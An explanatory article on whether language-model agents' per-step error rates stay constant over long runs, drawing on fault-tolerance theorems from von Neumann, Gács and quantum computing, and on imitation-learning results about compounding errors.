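# State-dependent and rising per-step error rates in long language-model runs

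## Per-step error rates and the assumption that they stay constant

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network that generates text piece by piece) works through a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result. These agents repair software, operate computers and analyse scientific data, and one attempt at a task can take hundreds of actions. Arguments about how reliable they can become often make the simplifying assumption that every action has the same chance of going wrong, whether early or late in the task. Experiments and recorded runs now give reasons to doubt this assumption. This matters most for efforts to make long runs reliable through checking and repetition, because the mathematics behind them requires the chance of error to stay below a fixed limit however long the run lasts.

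A step is one unit of the agent's work that can be right or wrong, such as a call to an outside tool, a move in a puzzle or an update to a running total. A trajectory, or run, is the sequence of steps and observations in one attempt. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of real agent runs into a thought, an action and the observation that came back. The runs averaged 28 steps on software repairs and 33 on tasks in a computer terminal, and the longest had 200. The context is the text a model reads before it produces its next output, including its own earlier outputs, right or wrong. A thinking model is one trained to write out reasoning before it answers.

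### The constant-rate model

Suppose a task takes N steps, each building on the one before, and one mistake anywhere spoils the result. If each step comes out right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, the chance of getting through all N is p^N. Set that equal to a success rate s, solve for N, and the result is the horizon, the length of task the agent completes with probability s:

N = ln(s) / ln(p)

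An agent with p = 0.99 has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, that rises to about 693 steps, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten allows a task about ten times as long. For a 90% chance of success, the task can be only about 10 steps long at p = 0.99 and 105 at p = 0.999.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the constant-error model. Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, used it in slides for a debate in March 2023 to argue that language models of the current type were doomed. LeCun (2024) made the same case in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. If each token, or word fragment, has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1−e)^n, and he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, reasoned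 the same way about planning, saying that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", as Computer Weekly reported. Taken literally, those figures give a success probability of 0.99^5000, or about 10^−22. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to make a more optimistic point. When per-step accuracy is close to 1, a small gain greatly increases the length of task a model can finish, so progress that looks slow on short tests may hide fast growth in that length. They offered this only as an illustration, and their experiments showed step accuracy falling during a run.

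The algebra is sound, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error probability is the same at every position, errors at different positions are independent, and errors are never repaired. Miranda adds that dropping any of them makes success fall more slowly. That is right when errors can be repaired, but when the error rate varies, the effect depends on the direction of change. A rate that rises during the run makes success fall faster than p^N.

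An early reply to LeCun, in a forum comment on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, was that a model writing out its reasoning can correct a wrong answer it has already written, so the chance of a wrong result can fall as the text gets longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much such recovery could matter. In its model, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 3% per step, while a contaminated run fails for good with probability 5% per step and returns to clean with probability r. About one run in ten survives 100 steps when r = 0, compared with about six in ten when r = 0.25. These numbers are illustrative, but a clean run has the same 3% chance of going wrong at its next step in both cases.

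Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, challenge the assumption that the error rate is constant across tokens. On their reading of earlier work, only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. They give these "key" tokens a high error rate and the rest a rate near zero. If the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, the chance of success decays more slowly than an exponential. That slower growth is a hypothesis, though, and the evidence they cite fits it poorly. If the share stays at 9%, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and the decay is still exponential, with a different constant.

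In the same forum discussion, a defender of the original argument explains the decay by saying that each generated token takes the model a little further from the human text it learned from, and that the model then continues as if its mistakes were correct. In that explanation the error rate rises after errors, but the formula (1−e)^n treats e as constant.

### Three different error rates

Part of the trouble is that people speak of "the" error rate when there are several.

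The per-step error rate is the share of runs in which a given step is wrong, whether or not earlier steps were right. Sinha and colleagues measure its complement, step accuracy. They count an update to a running total as correct if it follows from the previous total, even when that total was wrong. The first-error hazard is the chance that a step is wrong given that every earlier step was right. (In survival statistics, a hazard is the chance of dying now among those still alive.) The history-conditional error rate is the chance that a step is wrong given everything earlier in that run, including any mistakes.

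Of these, the first-error hazard is the one to multiply. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as λ_t for step t and use the chain rule of probability to show that the chance of an error-free run is exactly

(1−λ_1)(1−λ_2)…(1−λ_N)

however the steps depend on one another. Multiplying ordinary per-step success rates carries no such guarantee. Their example is an agent with two steps that both succeed if a single coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time and the product is one quarter, but the true chance of success is one half. Let the second step succeed on tails instead, and the true chance drops to zero while the product stays at a quarter.

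A run of ten steps shows how far the quantities can come apart. Imagine an agent that gets a step wrong 2% of the time while its context contains no errors, and 30% of the time once the context contains at least one. (These are made-up numbers.) In a run where step 4 is the first to go wrong, the history-conditional error rate is 2% for steps 1 to 4 and 30% for steps 5 to 10. The first-error hazard is 2% at every step, because it looks only at runs whose context is still clean. The per-step error rate averages over clean and spoiled runs, and it climbs as spoiled runs pile up:

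| Step | First-error hazard | Runs already containing an error | Per-step error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 2% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 2% | 16.6% | 6.7% |
| 100, if the run went on | 2% | 86.5% | 26.2% |

The chance of getting all ten steps right is 0.98^10, about 82%. Multiplying the success rates measured at each of the ten steps would give 64%. Lin and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where later actions use the results of earlier ones. Beyond a few steps, the product of the per-step success rates understated how often runs stayed free of errors.

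A second agent's error rate does not depend on its past mistakes and rises by half a percentage point per step, from 2% at step 1 to 6.5% at step 10. A plot of step accuracy alone would hardly distinguish the two agents, because their per-step error rates follow almost the same curve. But the second agent has a 65% chance of an error-free run, compared with 82% for the first, and removing old errors from the context would help only the first.

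### What a model's own errors can and cannot change

Sinha and colleagues call the first agent's weakness self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to err because its context contains its own earlier errors. By definition, self-conditioning cannot raise the first-error hazard, because the context contains no errors until the first one occurs. This holds only for errors that are counted, since a step can pass as correct and still leave sloppy work in the context. On a task where any error is fatal, self-conditioning therefore does not affect the success rate, and a success rate that falls faster than p^N needs another explanation.

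*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect for short sequences, then dropped to zero around a characteristic length, more steeply than exponential decay. The paper concludes that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. If accuracy means that the whole sequence is right, as the comparison with exponential decay implies, then a single mistake already makes the sequence wrong, so the effect must come from something other than earlier mistakes, such as the number of earlier steps.

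Self-conditioning starts to matter when the run continues after an error, because a user tolerates the mistake or a checker repairs it. Fault-tolerant systems are designed for this situation, to keep working when parts fail. A repair that corrects the result but leaves the faulty output in the context would save the first toy agent's task but leave its error rate at 30%. Errors also cluster in real runs. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong after a wrong step. Task difficulty may explain some of this, since a hard task produces errors in bunches even if no error causes another. Wang and colleagues give this caution about observational results in general.

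Growing context and drift can each raise the chance of error even in a run that has had no errors so far, so either can increase all three quantities.

### How a rate can change during a run

Per-step error rates can vary with past errors, with length or position, or as the agent slowly drifts.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models dependence on past errors with a simple recurrence. The failure probability at step t is q, its value on an error-free history, plus a constant c times the sum of all earlier failure probabilities. If q is the same at every step, the failure probability at step t is q(1+c)^(t−1). With q = 1% and c = 0.05, it reaches about 11% at step 50. The paper presents the recurrence as an intuition, valid only while the probabilities stay below one, and does not fit q or c to data. It also notes that a positive c does not guarantee a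 rising failure rate if some steps are harder than others.

The per-step error rate may depend on length or position because later steps are harder in themselves or because the same step comes after a longer context, and experiments often vary the two together. Neither effect has to occur. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested models on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, and reported a per-step error rate that was "remarkably stable" as the number of disks increased.

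Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour, beliefs or goals over a long run. It can begin without a step that anyone would mark as wrong, and it does not necessarily increase with the amount of text. Wang and colleagues discuss a simulated vending business in which every model had runs that derailed, and the breakdowns did not coincide with the context filling up.

Proofs that redundancy can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts require each part's error rate to stay below a fixed value, the error threshold, for as long as the computation runs. A rising rate can still meet this condition if it levels off below the threshold, but one that keeps rising towards 1 will exceed the threshold in any long enough run.

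Several kinds of evidence bear on which of these happens. Mathematics can show what follows from a given pattern of errors, but not that a real agent has that pattern. Theoretical models can show that some mechanism would be enough to make the rate rise. Controlled experiments can isolate causes. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's history at a fixed length, which separates self-conditioning from the effect of a longer context, though on an artificial task. Success rates on tasks of different lengths give evidence about the first-error hazard, but long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* took this hazard to be constant, and Ord's later *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* took it to be falling. Recorded agent runs come from real work, but few are still error-free at late steps,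 where the hazard is hardest to estimate. At a constant hazard of 1% per step, only about 7 runs in 1,000 are still free of errors after 500 steps. Systems built for reliability can show that a low error rate is achievable over a very long run, at least for the kind of task their builders chose.

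## What fault-tolerance proofs require of the error rate

Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956) showed how to build a reliable machine from parts that each fail occasionally. The machine is a network of simple components, which he called organs. Each organ takes in yes-or-no signals and outputs one, which is wrong with probability e.

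Without protection, such a network gradually loses its information. Von Neumann's example is a memory organ that stores one bit by sending a signal round a loop. If each cycle flips the bit with probability e, the probability that the bit is correct after s cycles is ½ + ½(1−2e)^s. With e = 1%, this probability is about 57% after 100 cycles and keeps falling towards 50%, where the output carries no information about the input.

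### Copies, votes and restoring stages

His first remedy was to run three copies of the machine on the same input and pass their outputs to a majority organ, which outputs whichever value at least two of its inputs share. The majority organ is also unreliable, so the error rate of the final output cannot fall below e. If e is small, voting can stop errors from accumulating beyond a level close to e. But if every stage of a long computation needs three copies of everything before it, the number of organs roughly triples with each stage. A computation 160 stages deep would take about 3^160 organs, or 2 × 10^76.

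His second design, multiplexing, avoids this. A bundle of N lines carries each signal, and the bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and as "no" if at most 7% are. Executive stages alternate with restoring stages. An executive stage does the computing, line by line, and can increase the share of wrong lines, because errors in two input bundles may add up in the output bundle. A restoring stage then brings the lines closer to agreement by copying every line three times, shuffling the copies, and taking a majority vote within each new group of three. If 10% of the lines were wrong, about 2.8% are wrong afterwards, plus whatever errors the voting organs add.

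The shuffle matters because three copies of one line are all right or all wrong together, so a vote among them would change nothing. Von Neumann warned that without the shuffle, a network with feedback could reach a state where "the machine remembers its mistakes" and perpetuates them.

With e = 0.5%, he estimated that a multiplexed operation fails with probability 2.7% for bundles of 1,000 lines and about 1.6 × 10^−10 for bundles of 10,000. He argued that the required redundancy grows only logarithmically with the size of the computation. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) reports that Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made that argument rigorous. The paper itself studies signals with more than two possible values, which is closer to the case of a language model because a model's wrong answers can differ from one another.

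### The majority recursion and its threshold

Suppose each of the three inputs to a majority organ is wrong with probability x, independently of the others, and that all three would agree if nothing had gone wrong. At least two are wrong with probability

3x²(1−x) + x³ = 3x² − 2x³

The output is wrong if the organ works and most of its inputs are wrong, or if the organ fails and most of its inputs are right. Adding the two cases gives the error probability after the vote:

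x′ = e + (1−2e)(3x² − 2x³)

Feeding x′ back in as the new x shows what happens over many stages. The error level settles where x′ = x. One solution is always x = ½, which is the useless state. Dividing it out leaves the quadratic (1−2e)x² − (1−2e)x + e = 0, whose roots are

x = ½(1 ± √((1−6e)/(1−2e)))

These are real numbers different from ½ only if e is below 1/6. Below that value, any starting error level under ½ moves to the smaller root. This root is only slightly above e when e is small, but it climbs towards ½ as e approaches 1/6, and is already about 0.31 at e = 0.15. When e is at or above 1/6, the only resting point is ½, and every starting level drifts there. In the table, both cases start with 20% of signals wrong.

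| Voting stages | Error level, e = 0.01 | Error level, e = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.2% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 1.03% | 37.2% |
| 10 | 1.03% | 43.0% |
| Limit | 1.03% | 50% |

The 1/6 threshold applies only to this gate under favourable conditions. Some organs in a real network compute instead of voting, so their inputs differ even when correct, and their errors can add up. To allow for this, von Neumann's first rigorous construction needed e below 0.73%, and he estimated a threshold of 1.07% for multiplexing with a different basic organ. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends the analysis to majority gates with more inputs, which tolerate more noise. For five inputs, the same calculation gives a threshold of 7/30, or about 23%.

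The threshold also depends on how many signals a component reads. Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, proved that replicating every unit of a certain type of network protects it against random output flips if their probability is below about 1/(5.4k), where k is the largest number of inputs any unit reads. With k = 10, the limit is about 1.8%. At flip rates above 1/(2k), or 5% for the same k, replication can make failure more likely, and a unit that should fire when any of its k inputs is on fails with a probability that tends to one. The error rate an agent must stay below therefore depends on the redundancy scheme and the type of error.

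### Constant, independent and bounded error rates

Von Neumann's calculations assume that every organ fails with the same probability, whatever else has happened. This combines several assumptions, and an agent may satisfy one while violating another.

A constant rate means that the per-step error rate is the same at every step. Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the probability of errors at other steps. A ceiling means that the history-conditional error rate never exceeds some value ε, whatever happened before. An agent whose error rate moves between 0.1% and 1% depending on its past has neither a constant rate nor independent errors, but it has a ceiling of 1%. Another agent might get every step wrong in one run out of a hundred and every step right in the rest. Its per-step error rate is a constant 1%, but its ceiling is 100%, because after one mistake it is certain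 to make another at the next step.

Early in his lectures, von Neumann described an assumption he called "a good deal more realistic", under which malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network but have a probability of at most ε in any particular state. Near the end, he called the constant rate unrealistic because a component's failure probability may change with its history or with time, but he left the harder case to others. The constant rate is the easiest of these assumptions to drop. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) states von Neumann's result for gates that fail independently with any probability below ε.

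Theorem 1 of *A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) is the clearest theorem that assumes a ceiling on the error rate without assuming that errors are independent. It concerns cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that all update at once based on their neighbours' states. The construction replaces each cell of a one-dimensional machine with a whole plane of copies. At every tick, each cell takes a majority vote among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours in the plane, then carries out the ordinary computing rule. This lopsided vote, devised by Andrei Toom, makes islands of wrong cells shrink.

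The condition is that each cell breaks the rule with probability at most ε, given any past of the entire grid and any current states of the other cells. If ε is below 1/(32 × 24^8), about 3 × 10^−13, and the planes are infinite, then each cell is wrong with probability at most 96ε at every time.

The proof traces a wrong cell back to the faults that caused it. These form a tree, and a tree containing n faults has at most 4(n−1) links. With r = 24, the largest number of connections at any point, there are at most 2r(2r²)^k possible trees with k links. Any particular set of n faults has probability at most ε^n, because the ceiling applies to each fault in turn, given the others before it. Adding up all the trees gives at most

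2rε / (1 − 16r^8ε)

which is below 4rε = 96ε under the stated condition. Nothing in this requires a constant rate. The tiny threshold comes from a generous count of the trees, so it guarantees success below 3 × 10^−13 but does not locate the point of failure. With finite planes, Gács's bound has an additional term that grows in proportion to the running time. For small enough ε this term shrinks exponentially as the planes get wider, so a longer computation needs somewhat more redundancy.

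A language-model agent more closely resembles a Turing machine than a grid of cells. A Turing machine is an idealised computer in which one active unit moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Çapuni and Gács (2021), in *A reliable Turing machine*, proved that such a machine can carry out arbitrarily long computations even when its active unit is noisy. Their condition is that for any chosen set of k steps, the chance that all k are faulty is at most ε^k. This condition holds if the error rate at each step is at most ε whatever happened earlier, because the bounds can be multiplied step by step, as before.

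Their machine divides the tape into blocks and does the main processing for each simulated step three times, then votes before changing the stored information. It makes frequent short zigzags to detect damage before moving far in the wrong direction. This handles isolated bursts of faults. To survive rarer, larger bursts, the machine simulates a copy of itself one level up, which simulates another, and so on. Each level corrects damage too extensive for the one below. If the original machine would write its answer at time t, the reliable one has the answer in place by about t(log t)^(a log log t), for some constant a, and that answer is correct with probability at least 1 − O(ε).

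The theorem gives no usable number for ε, and its conditions are demanding. The input must arrive in an error-correcting code. Faults can affect only what the active unit does when it acts. They cannot change the program or any symbol the unit is not touching. Çapuni and Gács added the protection for the tape because a single active unit could not repair its memory fast enough if a constant fraction of it decayed at every step. Gács (1986) wrote that reliable computation "must use massive parallelism" when all stored information decays. A language-model agent's saved text usually stays intact. If the model misreads that text more often as it gets longer, the misreadings are faults of the active unit, and its total fault rate, including them, must stay below ε.

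The condition is easy to misapply to an agent that reacts to its own mistakes. The toy agent from the previous section has an error rate of 2% in a clean context and 30% once the context contains an error. The chance that its first k steps are all wrong is 0.02 × 0.3^(k−1). For any ε below 30%, this exceeds ε^k once k is large enough, so the rate to compare with a threshold is 30%. Wiping errors from the context after each repair would lower this rate to 2%.

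Quantum computing has theorems of the same type, because its components fail often and its calculations are long. In *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*, Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill proved that the threshold is at least 2.73 × 10^−5 when faults occur independently but an adversary chooses what each fault does. They use an error-correcting code that can repair one error, so a protected operation fails only if two faults occur close together in the circuit. If unprotected operations fail at rate ε and there are A harmful pairs of places, the protected operation fails at a rate of roughly Aε², which is lower than ε whenever ε is below 1/A. The same protection can then be applied to circuits built from protected operations, and after k layers the failure rate is roughly (Aε)^(2^k)/A. With 1/A equal to the proven threshold and ε = 10^−5, three layers reduce the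 rate to about 9 × 10^−9.

Their proof also extends to noise correlated in space and time. Local stochastic noise, a standard condition in this field, also requires that the probability of k chosen operations all failing be at most ε^k. The computer must still run operations in parallel and have a supply of fresh quantum bits to carry away accumulated errors.

There is a separate dispute about whether hardware meets such conditions over long computations. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) accepts the theorem but questions the extrapolation from experiments. Researchers have measured how fast errors fall as code distance (a measure of redundancy) increases from 3 to 7, and assumed that the same improvement continues to distance 30. Measuring an agent's error rate over 50 steps and applying it to 50,000 raises a similar problem.

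### When past errors raise the rate

A simple model shows how dependence on past errors can leave the error rate stable. Let e₀ be the error rate with no past errors, and let the chance of an error at the next step be

e₀ + b × (share of past steps that were wrong)

with b between 0 and 1. If the share settles at some value s, then s = e₀ + bs, so

s = e₀/(1−b)

With e₀ = 2% and b = 0.5, the long-run error rate is 4%. With b = 0.9 it is 20%, ten times the starting rate. *A complete characterization of a correlated Bernoulli process* (González-Navarrete, Lambert and Vázquez Guevara, 2024) analyses this model under different parameter names and proves that the share of errors converges to the long-run rate with probability one for every b below 1, provided the formula always gives a valid probability.

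If e₀ + b reaches 1, a history full of errors makes the next error certain, and the rate climbs toward its only steady state, an error at every step. For e₀ = 2%, this requires b to be at least 0.98. Feedback on the number of past errors, rather than their share, is far more dangerous. If each past error adds a fixed amount to the rate, however small, the rate keeps climbing until every step is wrong, because the count never goes down.

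The error rate can also take a very long time to settle. The expected share of errors, by the formulas of González-Navarrete and colleagues, is already 3.8% after 100 steps with b = 0.5. With b = 0.9 it is 8% after 100 steps, 13% after 10,000 and 15% after a million. An experimenter who watched such an agent for a few hundred steps would see the rate only rise, and could not easily tell that it has a limit.

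Above b = ½, the effects of chance events early in a run also fade unusually slowly, so the error rates of two runs of the same agent can differ for a long time. *Functional central limit theorem for dependent models with finite memory* (2025) shows that fluctuations are of the ordinary size in a related model where steps depend on a limited part of the past. An agent that sees only its most recent steps might be more predictable for the same reason. But if b stays the same within that window, the average error rate still settles at e₀/(1−b). Lowering it requires removing errors from what the model sees or making the model less sensitive to them.

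The settled value is also an average, whereas the theorems above require a ceiling on the error rate. With b = 0.5, the long-run rate is 4%, well below 1/6. But after a run of early mistakes the chance of another can reach 52%, so the ceiling would have to be at least that high. Redundancy might still work, because the ceiling is only a sufficient condition, but a proof would have to show separately that such histories are rare or that the system escapes from them.

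As with any self-conditioning, the chance of a completely error-free run does not depend on b. It is (1−e₀)^n over n steps.

### Correlation between steps and correlation between copies

At a fixed average error rate, a long error-free run is more likely when errors are positively correlated between steps than when they are independent.

A 100-step run with an average error rate of 1% per step has one expected error, however the errors are distributed. But the chance of a run with no errors is higher when the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs. If errors are independent, that chance is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If half of all runs have an error rate of zero and the other half have independent errors at a rate of 2% per step, it is about 0.57. If errors are perfectly correlated, so that one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the other 99 have no errors, it is 0.99.

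*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the general limits. If a chain succeeds only when every step does, its chance of success is at least one minus the sum of the error rates and at most the reliability of the weakest step. Here the range is 0 to 0.99. The chance is 0 when every run contains exactly one error, at a random step, which is an extreme form of negative correlation. Multiplying the steps' reliabilities gives 0.37, which is correct for independent errors but is neither the best nor the worst case.

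The comparison holds the average fixed. Self-conditioning instead raises the average and leaves the share of clean runs unchanged.

Voting among redundant copies is less effective when their errors are correlated. Suppose three copies each get a step wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always err together, which is no better than a single copy. Without independence, von Neumann could guarantee only that the error rate after a vote was at most e + 3x, where x is the error rate of each input and e is that of the voting component. This bound is greater than x, so the guarantee gets worse at every stage.

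Adding copies does not always help when they share a cause of error. Suppose 5% of inputs are misleading, and each copy gets those wrong 80% of the time and the rest wrong about 6% of the time. The average error rate is still 10%. As the number of copies grows, the majority vote becomes right on all the ordinary inputs and wrong on all the misleading ones, so its error rate approaches 5%. If each copy got the misleading inputs wrong only 40% of the time, adding copies would eventually make the vote right on those too. Aksu proves that the error rate has a floor of this kind exactly when a shared cause can make the voters less accurate than chance.

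Copies of a language model that read the same context, with the same earlier mistake in it, have a shared cause of error. This is why the ceiling on the error rate in Gács's theorem has to hold given the states of all the other cells at the same moment, as well as given the past. An overall error rate of 1% for one copy doesn't meet this condition if the rate is 90% whenever the copy beside it is wrong.

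### What recent papers on agents assume

Recent theorems about language-model agents borrow from this mathematics, and they differ in what they assume.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) relies on voting and takes its numbers from distributed computing. In that field, reaching agreement despite f faulty machines takes 3f+1 machines if the faulty ones may behave arbitrarily, even maliciously, and 2f+1 if they merely stop. The paper places a model's errors in the milder category because they are "incorrect but not adversarial". Although a wrong answer differs from a stopped machine, 2f+1 voters are still enough if a trusted program counts the votes, since the f+1 correct ones outnumber the rest. But it is hard to know how often more than f will be wrong, because errors can coincide even without malice. Five agents with a 5% error rate produce a wrong majority about 0.12% of the time if their errors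 are independent, and 5% of the time if they always err together.

Aksu's main results explicitly assume that repeated votes are independent and that different verifiers err independently of one another, both on right answers and on wrong ones. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. One acceptance raises the chance of being right to 95%, and a second, from an independent verifier with the same rates, raises it to 99.5%. A second verifier that always repeated the first one's verdict would leave it at 95%. The paper's later section on shared causes drops the independence assumption for voting and derives the floor described above.

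*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes less independence between steps. It considers a task of n steps in which a wrong choice is irreversible and leaves no later sign of the error. The agent draws several samples at each step before committing. The theorems assume that these samples are independent and identically distributed, with an advantage γ over guessing. They keep the total chance of failure below δ by holding each step's chance below δ/n and adding these up, which is valid however the steps depend on one another. The total number of model calls is then of order nγ^−2 log(n/δ). Going from 100 steps to 10,000, with δ = 1%, raises the number of samples per step by only about half. The result requires γ to stay above a fixed value at every step of a run that has been correct so far. If the advantage shrank as the run got longer, the number of samples needed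 per step would grow with 1/γ².

The same paper derives a rule for how often an agent should verify its work and roll back to the last good state on failure. It is related to the Young–Daly rule, which assumes a constant failure rate and sets how often a long computation should save its state. In a simple version of the paper's rule, with a 1% error rate per step and a check that takes as much work as ten steps, checking about every 27 steps minimizes the total work. On GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, forecasts based on separate development data gave the best interval at every level of checking overhead that Zhao and colleagues tested. Such a rule only needs the error rate to stay roughly constant between two checks, and rolling back can also remove the failed attempt from the context.

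*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models networks in which an agent may abstain, a verifier may time out or a message may get lost, but any verdict that arrives is correct. The paper derives thresholds for how much can go missing before the network can no longer resolve its task, and it explicitly excludes confident wrong answers and correlated failures. All the noise enters at the start, and the message exchange that follows is deterministic. No error rate can rise from round to round, so the theorem does not apply to an agent that deteriorates during a run.

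In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, He (2026) models agents whose reliability varies with load. Agents in a tree pass summaries upwards, and each finding survives a summary of b items with probability Cb^−δ, independently of the others. He estimates δ at 0.34 from 600 research runs by deployed agents, so a finding that competes with ten times as many others is a little less than half as likely to survive. The model also assumes that each instruction from one agent to another goes astray independently, about 6% of the time. It therefore predicts more failures in runs with more handovers. The data are consistent with this, although He notes that the support comes essentially from one of the agent frameworks studied.

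## Theoretical models in which the error rate rises with length

Fault-tolerance theorems assume a given error rate for each component. Other theoretical work tries to explain why a language model's error rate would rise over a long task. The oldest explanation is that models are trained only on correct histories. Two papers from 2026 instead base their explanations on attention, the operation that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier piece of text.

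### Learning only from correct histories

A language model first learns by predicting each token of existing text from the text before it. When the model later generates text, it predicts from its own output, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe the result as small inaccuracies that compound until the sequence no longer resembles the training data.

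The mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's demonstrations. For example, a self-driving car may have learned only from a good driver who stays in the middle of the lane. One steering error takes the car to a position the driver never occupied, where it has no example to copy, so another error becomes more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on the resulting cost that grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states this bound for a learner that disagrees with the expert in a fraction e of the situations the expert encounters. If no step can cost more than 1, the learner's expected cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²e.

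To see where the square comes from, suppose the learner errs with probability e at each step until its first mistake, and then gets every later step wrong. There are T chances to make the first mistake, and it spoils about half the run on average, so the expected number of wrong steps is roughly T²e/2. If every mistake stayed isolated, it would be Te. With e = 0.1%:

| Steps T | Expected wrong steps if mistakes stay isolated | Expected wrong steps if the first mistake spoils the rest | Bound T²e |
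| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Growth slows in the last row because a run of 1,000 steps cannot contain more than 1,000 wrong ones.

The error rate can rise even when mistakes are not permanent. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. With e = 1%, their formula gives an expected 28.7 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if errors did not affect later steps. Von Neumann's one-bit memory, in which a slip reverses everything that follows until another slip reverses it back, gives the same total. Whether its error rate rises depends on the scoring. Compared with the correct sequence, step 100 is wrong in 43% of runs. If a step counts as right whenever it follows from the previous one, as in Sinha and colleagues' running totals, step 100 is wrong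 in 1% of runs, the same as step 1.

Exposure bias adds errors only after the first mistake. It is therefore a reason to expect self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. It gives no reason to expect a rise in the first-error hazard, which is the chance of a mistake at a step when every earlier step was correct. In the worst case, one mistake spoils every later step, and the error rate has no ceiling below 100%.

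Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the learner on situations that it gets itself into:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner attempts the task, sometimes with the expert taking over for some of the steps.
3. The expert labels every situation from those attempts with the action it would have taken.
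4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

If the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to is e, its extra cost is at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small when a car drifts within its lane, because a good driver recovers in a few steps, but it can be close to T when the car goes off a cliff, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. The e in this bound also differs from the e in T²e and may be larger, because it includes errors in the unfamiliar situations that follow a mistake. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

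### When the quadratic cost disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that a learner can often avoid quadratic growth in total error, even without an expert to correct its mistakes. The paper's analysis starts from ρ, the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in the run, rather than from the average error per step, as the older analysis does.

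If a run's total reward is at most R, the learner loses at most Rρ on average, because it loses nothing in runs where it never disagrees with the expert. When the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, ρ is the same on the learner's runs as on the expert's, because the two kinds of run are identical up to the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's situations to the learner's therefore adds no further loss.

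How small ρ becomes depends on training. With the logarithmic loss, which is the standard choice for language models, fitting each step is equivalent to fitting the probability of whole runs. Foster and colleagues proved that with n demonstrations and a set Π of candidate models, the learner's loss is at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the task does not appear. If every step earns up to one point, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to length. If the whole run earns a single point, the bound doesn't grow at all.

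This requires that the expert be deterministic, that one of the candidate models match it exactly, and that the model use the same parameters at every step, as transformers (the networks behind current language models) do. If the expert acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length. Language-model pretraining looks more like this case, because people continue the same text in many different ways.

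Foster and colleagues also trained models to imitate a simulated walking figure and an Atari player, and these models did not get significantly worse as runs got longer. In a text task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, performance fell with length. A measure of the expert network's complexity also rose with length, which fits the theory, since longer sequences would then need a richer set of candidate models.

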